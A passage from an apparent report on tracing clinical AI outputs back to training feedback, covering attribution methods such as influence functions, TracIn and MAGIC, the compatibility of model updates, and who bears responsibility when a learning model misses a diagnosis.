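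Training usually begins from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and that difference can easily hide the effect of one override. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes the average effect of an example over many possible runs from its effect on one specific model. In the example above, removing A lowers the score by 0.15 in one order and 0.45 in the other, so the average of 0.30 is wrong for both. A patient who disputes a diagnosis needs the figure for the model that made it, so the engineer has to reproduce the original run with the same starting parameters and order of examples.

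Duplicates cause a different problem, as Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. If ten doctors make the same override and together decide the outcome, leave-one-out retraining may still give each doctor a contribution near zero, because removing any one override changes almost nothing.

### Estimates from saved checkpoints

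Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from statistics into modern machine learning. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated change in the loss on a test case after removing example z is

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The two gradients show how the parameters would have to move to fit the test case and the training example. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Removing one example has little effect in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters would quickly worsen the fit to the other examples, but it can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

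The method needs only the final checkpoint and the training data. It worked well in a test that Koh and Liang designed using the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. They removed 20 of the 24 children, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted to hospital. A simple model trained on these records then misjudged many other children. When Koh and Liang traced one of the errors, they found that each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The model's weights alone would not have exposed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

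That model was a logistic regression, which suits the method because its loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it. Neither is guaranteed for a neural network, but Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a network with 2,616 parameters. However, they continued training from the existing parameters after removing each example, which probably made agreement easier than retraining from scratch would have.

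TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up an example's effects during training. In its ideal form, it records how much the loss on the test case falls each time the model trains on the example. These contributions sum exactly to the total change, as +0.30 and −0.45 do in the two-override example. Since few developers save the parameters after every step, the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints:

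TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_i ∇ℓ(θ_i, z) · ∇ℓ(θ_i, z′)

The sum runs over the saved checkpoints θ_i, and η_i is the step size at each checkpoint. The product of the two gradients is positive when a step that helps the model fit the training example z also helps it fit the test case z′.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly as a way to find mislabelled images. When they mislabelled 10% of a training set, the first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. A hospital could use such a ranking to choose which overrides to recheck. The ranking would probably find fewer mistaken approvals than mistaken overrides, because approvals agree with the model, as the false labels in error amplification do.

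The checkpoint version also loses the order of the training examples. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), two identical examples nearly always get different scores if the calculation follows every training step, but the same score if it uses checkpoints. Garima and colleagues regard this as something of an improvement, since the order would change in another run. But someone investigating one particular model loses information that may have determined the decision.

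The table shows the results of applying these methods to the two overrides, in the order A then B. The effects shown are on the new patient's score rather than on a loss.

| Method | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, following every step | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| Leave-one-out replay | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | +0.375 | 0 |
| Influence function, final checkpoint | +0.75 | 0 |

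The last two rows show no influence from B, although B changed "disease" to "no disease". By the end of training, the model scores B's patient at exactly 0, as the label requires, so the gradient for B is zero. The test is harsh on influence functions because they assume that training has converged to the minimum loss, and this model stopped after two steps. But a model that keeps learning in use never converges either.

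### Following the actual training run

A more accurate approach tracks how later updates alter the effect of an earlier one. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, give the calculation. If an example changes the parameters by some amount at step k, each later step j multiplies that change by

J_j = I − η_j H_j

where I leaves the change as it is and H_j is the curvature of the loss on the examples used at step j. In the two-override example, A changes the weights by (0.30, 0). Multiplying by the matrix for B turns this into (0.15, −0.15), which explains why A's contribution of 0.30 had shrunk to 0.15 by the end.

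An exact calculation needs the parameters at every step, and in 2024 Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done one on a model with more than about 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It can separate stages of training, such as an initial dataset followed by a month of overrides. But it averages over possible orders within a segment, so it couldn't distinguish training on A then B from training on B then A if both fell in the same segment.

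MAGIC calculates the effect on one specific model exactly, at least for small changes. Ilyas and Engstrom give each training example a weight, which is 1 if the training includes it and 0 if it doesn't. They then work backwards through the run to find how the output would respond to a slight change in each weight. The backward calculation comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. The predicted output for any choice of weights w is

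f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1)

where f(1) is the output with every example included. For the two overrides, this gives contributions of +0.15 and −0.45, which match leave-one-out replay. If an engineer removes both, however, the formula predicts that the score will rise by 0.30, when it actually rises by 0.15. The formula adds the separate effects and ignores the interaction between them.

Researchers test such methods by repeatedly removing a random group of training examples and retraining the model. They score each method by the correlation between its predicted ranking of the results and the real one, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better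 than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data. Because the test removes groups of examples, it gives only indirect evidence about the effect of a single override.

The price of this accuracy is that each decision needs its own pass through the whole training run.

| Method | What the developer must have kept | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | All training data and the training program, plus the order and random choices to reproduce one specific model | One training run per example tested |
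| Influence functions | The final checkpoint and the training data | One or two passes over the training data, then little for each decision |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints, the step sizes and the training data | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints, the step sizes and the training data | About six times the cost of influence functions |
| MAGIC | The starting parameters, every example in its exact order, and all settings and random choices | Three to five training runs per decision |

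If an imaging model trains in a day on one machine, tracing a disputed diagnosis with MAGIC would take three to five days, which a hospital's supplier could afford. Tracing one complaint about a leading chatbot would mean repeating its training several times, which would be far too expensive.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to share computation among many decisions. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of several outputs, and the software can estimate the separate effects from enough of these combinations. With 100 passes for 500 decisions, the estimates' correlation with retraining was 0.45 for an image classifier and 0.55 for a language model with 92 million parameters, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for full MAGIC. Estimates from the shared passes might help an engineer choose which feedback to examine,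 but they are too inaccurate to settle a dispute.

Another way to save work is to collect the evidence during training. *Traceprop* (2026) stores a compressed form of each example's gradient as it is computed, which avoids a second pass through the data. This suits a system that learns continuously, since its developer can't always reconstruct the model as it was when an override arrived.

### How far back the methods can reach

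Even exact calculations can fail over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At 0.45% per step, a number grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over the whole run, far more than 32-bit arithmetic can hold. Nearly 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the numbers removed the overflow, but the correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was then only about 0.2, which could easily be chance.

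MAGIC worked much better on short stretches. On a model with 152 million parameters, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on each of four 100-step stretches. On a smaller model, its score fell to −0.08 on a 400-step stretch, but the longer stretches also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which analyses related methods, also identifies step size and run length as the main factors behind one important type of error.

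Cursor Tab collects users' reactions for 1.5 to 2 hours between training steps. If each round of collection leads to one step, 100 steps would cover about a week of feedback. The limit depends on the model and the step size, so it could be longer or shorter for Cursor. Still, tracing an output to a keystroke from last year looks far beyond current methods.

Lee and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in their random choices, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings of individual blocks of training text were almost uncorrelated between runs, but patterns for whole types of data recurred. When the researchers removed all the worked arithmetic examples for part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which partly explains why removing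 them had such a large effect.

A hospital is therefore more likely to get a dependable answer if it asks how one department's overrides affected the model than if it asks about a single override by one doctor. It can check the answer by retraining once without that department's data. A strong influence can also be harmful. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

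### When removing one override changes the next

All the methods so far assume that the rest of the training data would have stayed the same. But in a live system, an override changes the model's later outputs, and people respond to those outputs with different feedback.

Suppose the model starts again from the original weights and trains only on overrides. After override A, it gives patients with features (1, 0) a score of 0.70. The next such patient is healthy, so a doctor overrides the diagnosis of "disease", and the score falls to 0.35. An engineer could try to measure A's contribution by replaying the log without it, but the log would still include the second override. Without A, the model would have scored the second patient 0.40 and diagnosed "no disease", so the doctor would not have overridden it.

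| | Score for the second patient | Doctor's response | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.70 | Override | 0.35 |
| Replaying the log without A | 0.40 | Override, copied from the log | 0.20 |
| The live system without A | 0.40 | No override | 0.40 |

A lowered the final score by 0.05, because it led to a correction that more than cancelled A's own effect. The replay wrongly shows A raising the score by 0.15.

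Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, treats this problem mathematically and divides the effect of a piece of feedback into two parts:

full effect = average replay effect + Σ_c Q′(c) F(c)

Here c is one possible sequence of later data, and F(c) is the result of interest after the model has trained on c. Q′(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as the feedback gets more weight. In the example, the replay effect is +0.15 and the change in later feedback contributes −0.20. Rege proves that the two parts can have opposite signs even when a system makes only two choices.

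More replays can't show how the surroundings would have responded to a different model, because a log records only the responses to the model that was running. Rege constructs pairs of environments in which every possible replay gives identical results but the full effects differ.

Replay does give the right answer if later data don't depend on the model. Suppose the doctors in the example had recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the model's, and the model had trained on all of them. The healthy patient would have been labeled "no disease" with or without override A, and the live system would have reached 0.20, just as the replay did. Independent labels therefore make a model's history easier to trace, but for replay to be right, the model's outputs must also not affect which patients come in or what treatment they receive.

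For a simple learner choosing between two options, Rege shows that the gap between replay and the full effect shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. The proof requires that each option always have a reasonable chance of being chosen. A diagnostic model with a fixed threshold doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in the score can switch the output from one diagnosis to the other.

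If the system chooses its outputs at random with known probabilities, an analyst can sometimes recover the full effect from the log, using the kind of weighting that corrects for biased exposure in recommender systems. This works only if the model affects later events solely through its recorded outputs, and if anything the altered model might have done could also have occurred in the original run. The method may suit a video app that explores at random, but most hospitals would not want a diagnostic tool to randomize its outputs.

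Research on reinforcement learning has mostly avoided the problem. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) limits the question to recent data and a nearby checkpoint. Rege justifies such limits. If an analyst lets the later data respond to the change for a fixed number of rounds and then holds those data constant, the error is the total effect of the rounds left out. *RL-IF* (2026) instead defines an example's influence over several rounds of training, because the example's effect can spread through later updates and, in principle, through later data.

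*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether attribution methods could identify which attempts at a task had taught a language model a behaviour. The methods identified the relevant training steps four to five times as often as chance. However, a control that used only the size of each update did about as well, so the methods had found when the model was learning rather than which attempts taught it. The study had to generate new attempts for part of the analysis, because the training logs contained only hashes of the original text.

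An experiment can measure the full effect of a set of feedback. The developer runs two copies of the system, trains the second without one hospital's overrides, and randomly assigns users to the copies. Each copy then collects its own feedback, so the comparison includes the overrides' effect on later feedback. The developer has to plan the experiment in advance and can't use it to measure the effect of an override that has already shaped the only copy.

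### A written record of feedback

A developer can also record what feedback people gave and what the team did about it. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard form for this. The log starts by describing the data, the model and its measured performance, and ends by describing them again after all the changes. Each record in between states whom the team consulted and why, what information those people saw, what they said, which updates the team considered, and what effect each update had.

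One of the example logs describes a chatbot for asthma patients. A clinician listed the questions that usually come up in a consultation. The team considered fine-tuning the model on them, but the training results were unstable, so the team made answering those questions a system requirement instead. No gradient calculation could recover this history, because the clinician's advice never became training data. In another log, feedback led a streaming company to add a "like" button, which changed the data that every later version would learn from.

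The log is also useful for recording why a team rejected an update. Barker and colleagues advise testing updates one at a time where possible, to make each one's effect clear. Their demonstration with an image classifier shows the limits of that advice. The model started at 34% accuracy on a set of difficult images and had to reach 50%. Neither a larger network nor a new way of preparing the training images was enough alone, but together they raised accuracy to 55%. As with the two overrides, some of the gain came from combining the changes.

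A FeedbackLog can show that a piece of feedback led to a particular update and that the model's overall performance then changed, but not whether one patient's diagnosis would have been different without that feedback. Its reliability also depends on the people who write it, and a team that fills it in afterwards may give tidier reasons than it had at the time.

There is little evidence that such logs work in practice. Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, who expected the logs to help with audits and communication. One described technical staff who had lost track of which versions they were comparing in A/B tests, and why. Two worried about organising large numbers of logs, and two about chasing colleagues for their contributions. The form suits a consultation with a clinician much better than a constant stream of accepted and rejected code suggestions.

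For a system that learns from clicks, a developer could write one record for each update and attach a machine-generated list of the approvals and overrides used in it. A doctor could then check whether the version that read a scan had trained on a particular override, directly or through an earlier version. The list would also record the order of training, which MAGIC needs and which engineers can't recover later from the parameters.

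## When a person signs off, whose judgement is it?

A signature shows who accepted a decision, but not whose thinking went into it. When a clinician approves a model's output, colleagues' earlier overrides may have shaped that output through training. Much of the clinician's sense of when to trust the model may also come from working with a version the hospital has since replaced, and a log of the model's inputs and settings doesn't record that experience.

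### Trust learned on an older version

People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call this knowledge the user's mental model and give an example of how an update can make it outdated. A doctor uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she keeps relying on the system in the cases she should check.

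Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers playing a game. An AI named Marvin judged whether an object was defective, and the player could either accept its answer or get the right one from the computer and earn nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would break even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. They couldn't learn the task itself, because the right answers were random.

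Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong (small blue squares instead of all blue squares, for example), and these players did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than those who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

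Unlike the players, a radiologist can sometimes see that an answer is wrong, so a bad update may do less harm in a hospital. But the players learned the result after every object. A radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result or never learn it, and so would take much longer to notice that the model had changed.

### Scoring an update for new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

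C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. To test ordinary retraining, researchers trained pairs of models on real data, the old one on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. They averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Model | Task | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
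| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new version ranked patients better than the old one, yet it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The 60% figure probably exaggerates the problem. If the old model was right about 70% of patients and the new one was right about only 40% of those, the new one could be right about at most 58% of all patients, which would be odd for a model that ranks them so much better. A badly placed alarm threshold could explain how a model ranks patients better and still makes so many new errors.

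Ordinary training takes no account of what the old version got right, so Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

L_c = L + λD

L is the usual loss. D equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero otherwise, so with λ at 1, a new error counts twice as much as an old one. This made updates more compatible, and up to a point performance fell little, but pushing compatibility further did reduce performance. They also tried training the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, but this also teaches it the old one's mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's history with the system and gets a better trade-off on average, though the gains vary widely between users.

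Many hospital models rank patients by risk instead of giving a yes or no, and staff work down the list as far as time and beds allow. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) compares versions of such models using pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. A model orders a pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. The rank-based score is the share of the old version's correctly ordered pairs that the new version also orders correctly. In the paper's example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version orders 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new one gets one of the original 26 wrong, so the score is 25/26, or 96%.

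Since the AUC is the share of all such pairs that a model orders correctly, the two versions' AUCs set a minimum for the score:

minimum score = (AUC_old + AUC_new − 1) / AUC_old

An update that raises a model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 could still misrank up to 19% of the patient pairs that the old model ranked correctly and that clinicians had been able to rely on.

Ötles and colleagues trained updated models on intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, and repeated the procedure 40 times. When they chose the best of 150 ordinary updates, partly for compatibility, the compatibility score averaged 0.947. Including compatibility in the training loss raised the average to 0.966, which cut the reversed pairs from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUC fell by 0.009, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not test whether clinicians notice or care about reversals on this scale, and they say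 nobody yet knows what counts as a good score.

### How far updates change individual cases

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured how often an update changes a model's prediction for the same person. They used about 11,300 weeks of glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of very high blood sugar lasting at least three hours each. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared several ways of retraining as new batches arrived.

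Models updated on all past data had an average AUC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.60 for models that were never updated. Models updated on only the latest batch did little better than those never updated, and their performance varied the most.

Up to 7% of the weekly predictions flipped between high and low risk from one version to the next. Bilionis and colleagues also compared models with nearly the same overall performance and found that two such models typically disagreed on 20 to 32% of predictions. A developer who picks one of them for release therefore also determines the prediction for many individual patients, without evidence that the chosen model is right about them.

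Unstable predictions affected 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and 4.2% of older children compared with 1.3% of younger ones. With 496 people in the study, these gaps reflect only a few individuals, so their size is uncertain. The paper gives inconsistent figures for a second measure of instability (an average of 31.9% of individuals in one place, 9 to 17% in another), so the flip rates are safer to rely on. The model was also weak, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer patients close to the threshold, where a small change flips the prediction.

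Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found a much larger effect when an update added a new kind of data. Their original model ranked emergency patients three hours after arrival, using age, vital signs and similar information. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by then. Using 78,475 visits to one hospital and 100,000 stays at another, they compared this update with ordinary retraining on the old inputs by looking at which patients were listed among the 20% most likely to need admission.

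| | Retrained on the old inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital: all admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| First hospital: admitted patients without laboratory results on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital: all admitted patients on the list | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| Second hospital: admitted patients without laboratory results on the list | 22.6% | 4.9% |

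At the first hospital, each test set contained about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. Retraining put 167 of them on the list and the update only 38, although there were no new measurements for any of them. For each one the update dropped, it added about three admitted patients with results, so the usual overall measures improved.

At the first hospital, most of the drop came from one input, which recorded whether the patient had any test results. Doctors tend to test the patients they worry about, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk, which is true on average. The update's predictions for untested patients were closer to their actual admission rate than the retrained model's, but those who did need admission no longer appeared on the list.

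A low rank for an untested patient partly reflects a clinician's decision, made within the past three hours, not to order tests. If a second clinician takes the low rank as independent reassurance and doesn't order tests either, the first clinician's decision has in effect been counted twice.

Hospitals can largely repair the list without changing the model. When Siddappa and colleagues reserved the same share of places for untested patients as before, the list at the first hospital again included 18.7% of those who needed admission, and 38.1% of all admitted patients. Reserving places didn't fully restore the position of Black patients there, whose rate was 11.7%, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. These were simulated updates on old records, so they show missed alerts rather than injuries. Admission is also partly a doctor's choice, and a doctor who already expects to admit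 someone may order tests for that reason.

### One signature, traced back

Consider again a hospital that uses an imaging tool to look for lung scarring. The numbers in this example are invented. A radiologist has used version 4 for a year and has learned that it is very reliable for patients over 70 but much less reliable for younger ones. She therefore reads younger patients' scans closely and catches 80% of the tool's errors on them, but she looks only briefly at older patients' scans and catches 20%. Version 5 then arrives, with fewer errors overall. The table covers 1,000 scans, half from each age group.

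| | Errors, patients under 70 | Errors, patients over 70 | Errors the radiologist misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | 55 | 5 | 11 + 4 = 15 |
| Version 5 | 20 | 20 | 4 + 16 = 20 |

The tool makes a third fewer errors, yet more of them reach patients, because the radiologist is still checking for version 4's mistakes.

One of the 16 is a 74-year-old man. Version 5 gives his scan a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so the screen shows no scarring. The radiologist glances at the scan and approves the result. A year later the patient is short of breath, and a new scan shows advanced disease.

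The hospital has kept good records, so its investigators can make some comparisons. Version 4 gives the old scan a score of 0.57 and would have flagged it. The developer had trained version 5 on a year of overrides, including many in which the radiologist's colleagues dismissed faint scarring in older patients as normal ageing. When the developer retrains version 5 without those dismissals, it gives the scan a score of 0.54. Ten radiologists also read the scan, mixed in with other scans, without seeing any AI output, and seven report scarring.

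The tool's current output, the colleagues' overrides and the radiologist's trust in an older version all contributed to her signature. The tool would have flagged the scan if colleagues hadn't made those overrides, and the radiologist would probably have seen the scarring herself if she had read the scan closely. Since either change would probably have prevented the mistake, an investigator can't sensibly attribute 60% of the mistake to one factor and 40% to the other.

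Each person involved also has a fair defence. The colleagues were judging other patients and may have been right about every one, but the model generalised their decisions to a scan that none of them had seen. The developer released a version that made fewer errors. The radiologist trusted the model because of a year of good evidence, and nobody had told her that the evidence no longer applied. Her mistake doesn't depend on automation bias, though she is as subject to it as anyone else. Even a perfectly rational reader would have spent less time on the scans that version 4 rarely got wrong.

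### Nobody in control, or the wrong person blamed

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause. The argument starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by stating what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

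A machine that keeps learning breaks this arrangement, because its behaviour can change after its maker has written the manual. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns and one day makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving him waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and errors are unavoidable in any system that learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

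Matthias considers requiring an expert's signature to close the responsibility gap for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, but rejects the idea in a footnote. He argues that the system is meant for places that have no expert, and that if every machine had an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. The second point has proved partly wrong, since radiologists and software now read many of the same scans. But his objection still applies to a clinician who has 20 seconds for each scan, because by his condition the person signing is responsible only if they know enough and have a real chance to decide otherwise.

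In practice, people often blame someone anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, and she agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite a recurring blockage in the pipes. Blaming the operators drew attention away from designers, managers and regulators,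 who had at least as much control over what happened.

If the radiologist's screen looks the same under version 5 as it did under version 4, she is in a similar position to the operators. She acted on an outdated understanding of the system, and the people who could have corrected it were elsewhere. Elish's argument doesn't excuse her for glancing at a scan she was supposed to read, but it does mean that an inquiry that considers only her signature will miss most of what a hospital could change.

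Elish's and Matthias's arguments are compatible. There may be less blame to assign than people expect, and people may still assign all of it to whoever approved the decision.

### What adaptive medical systems add

Both arguments apply to many kinds of automation. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, examine what is different about medical systems that keep learning after release. These systems change over time (diachronic evolution). If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies also become different from each other, so two hospitals can get different answers for the same scan on the same day (synchronic variation). A doctor who works at both has to learn two changing sets of weaknesses.

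Hatherley and Sparrow admit that medicine already changes constantly and that doctors keep up through training, but they worry that a system may change faster than anyone can learn how it behaves. Doctors may also find it hard to tell a patient what would have led to a different recommendation. Some might try to steer the system by choosing which data to enter, as people do with music recommendations. That would make a later version's output even harder to attribute.

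Hatherley and Sparrow think adaptive decision support raises no special problem for consent, because doctors don't usually tell patients which technologies informed their advice. They see a problem with adaptive treatment, because someone who returns for a second session of AI-guided radiotherapy, or has it at another hospital, may face different risks from those they agreed to, and the manufacturer may not be able to say what the new risks are. The distinction is reasonable as long as the doctor really decides. Where doctors approve nearly everything without looking, the system is in effect making the decision, and a patient might well want to know that.

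Their discussion of fairness focuses on differences between sites. One hospital's copy may develop a bias or stop improving while others get better. Developers could prevent this with federated learning, in which all the copies learn together while each hospital keeps its own data. But a single shared model may serve the largest group of patients best, at the expense of groups that a local model would have learned to treat well.

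An update that helps patients in general can leave those who were already easiest to miss worse off. In the 2026 measurements at Siddappa and colleagues' first hospital, the update caught more patients overall. But among untested patients who needed admission, the chance of being on the list fell from 6.3% to 0.7% for those covered by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. This makes it hard to maintain Hatherley and Sparrow's view that change over time should not raise issues of fairness in itself, provided regulation ensures that patients' outcomes improve.

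### Who can still answer for the decision

One reply to Matthias is that anyone who installs a lift like his, which learns by trial and error, can foresee that it will sometimes leave people waiting, though nobody could have foreseen that it would strand this executive on this day. The installer can also add a rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. People are commonly responsible for harms whose kind they could foresee, even if they couldn't foresee the particular event. Matthias accepts a limited version of this, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

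The reply is stronger for most medical AI than for the lift, because medical models seldom change without human involvement. People choose the training data, set the release criteria and decide to replace version 4 with version 5. They can't predict the score of every future scan, but they can compare the two versions on patients over 70 before release and tell the radiologists what they find. Their duties continue after release. The Hastings Center's *For Ethical Use of AI in Medicine, Don’t Overlook Maintenance and Repair* argues that even a thorough design review can't anticipate every harm. Leaving a model unchanged is also a decision, and Bilionis and colleagues' results show that it can be worse than updating the model.

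Some harms will occur even if everyone does their job. Suppose the developer had tested version 5 on older patients and found no difference, the hospital had told its staff about the update, and the radiologist had read the scan carefully but still missed the scarring. Nobody would deserve blame. Matthias describes how society already shares the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. That seems right for learning systems too, since these harms are no more mysterious than a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. The responsibility gap is therefore real but fairly narrow where people control the updates, and widest for systems that change by themselves with no release gate.

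Another reply is that responsibility can attach to roles, each with duties that people agree in advance, so it doesn't require a single cause. In the traced case, the developer should have tested the update on different age groups, the hospital should have announced it and left enough time for reading scans, and the radiologist should have read this scan. All three can fail at once, and one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. They also don't all have to answer in the same way. The developer may owe the patient an explanation and a corrected version even if nobody there deserves blame.

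The usual objection to sharing responsibility among many people is that none of them will feel responsible. This is a serious danger when their duties are vague. If the rule is only that "the hospital oversees the AI", no one has a specific task. But a named person who must compare each new version with the last on patients over 70 knows what the job is and whether it is done.

Very frequent updates make role-based responsibility harder to maintain. A radiologist can keep up with two notices a year about where a model has changed, but nobody could keep up with one every five hours. At that pace, notifying users no longer gives them any control, and the duty shifts to the developer, who can penalise new errors in training or withhold updates that move the errors to different patients.

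*From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) explores the alternative of treating the machine itself as responsible in a purely legal sense. This might simplify compensation, but a machine has no money unless a person or company provides it, and holding it responsible does not improve the next version. In a later interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias argued that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which returns the emphasis to people with power over the technology.

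### Which answers depend on good records

Some of these duties are easy to check without knowing anything about the model's parameters, while others are impossible to check without detailed records.

| Who may have to answer | For what | What an inquiry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Choosing the tool, and giving staff too little time to check it | The contract, the maker's warnings and the staff rota |
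| Developer | Releasing a version without testing it on older patients | Test results for each version and patient group |
| Whoever monitors the tool | Missing a rise in errors | Patients' outcomes, linked to the version used |
| Radiologist | Approving without an adequate reading | What the screen showed and for how long, and whether anyone had told her of the update |
| Colleagues | Overrides that taught the model a mistake | The training data, their order and the means to retrain |

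The first of these depends least on the model's records. A hospital that gives radiologists 20 seconds per scan is responsible for that whichever version was running. Role-based responsibility generally has this advantage, because whoever should have tested an update is at fault for not testing it, whether or not the update harmed this patient. But to find out whether the update did harm him, investigators need to run the old and new versions on his scan, which they can't do if the developer has deleted version 4.

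The last row takes the most work for the least result. Even with complete training data, methods for tracing a model's behaviour are usually reliable only for large groups of overrides. It would also rarely be fair to hold one colleague responsible for what a model learned from one override. A doctor who corrects a diagnosis is treating the patient in front of them, and the people who decided to train on that correction are responsible for applying it to other patients.

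Incomplete records can also distort the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make this harder to give. The approval is the easiest part to record because the click comes with a name and a time. If a hospital logs its radiologists' approvals but not the model version, the notices to staff or the results of the release tests, even an honest inquiry will find detailed evidence about the person who signed and almost none about anyone else. To avoid making the radiologist a moral crumple zone, the hospital has to record the decisions of those who chose, updated and monitored the tool as carefully as it records the radiologist's.

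## What do regulators and liability law require of systems that change?

Regulators of medical AI concentrate on what a maker must do before a new version goes into use. They set far fewer requirements for the records needed to explain a particular output afterwards. In the earlier example, version 5 of an imaging tool missed a 74-year-old man's lung scarring. If he asks what went wrong a year later, after the maker has replaced version 5 with version 6, he will probably find it easier to learn which tests version 5 passed than what it did with his scan.

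### The American plan for future changes

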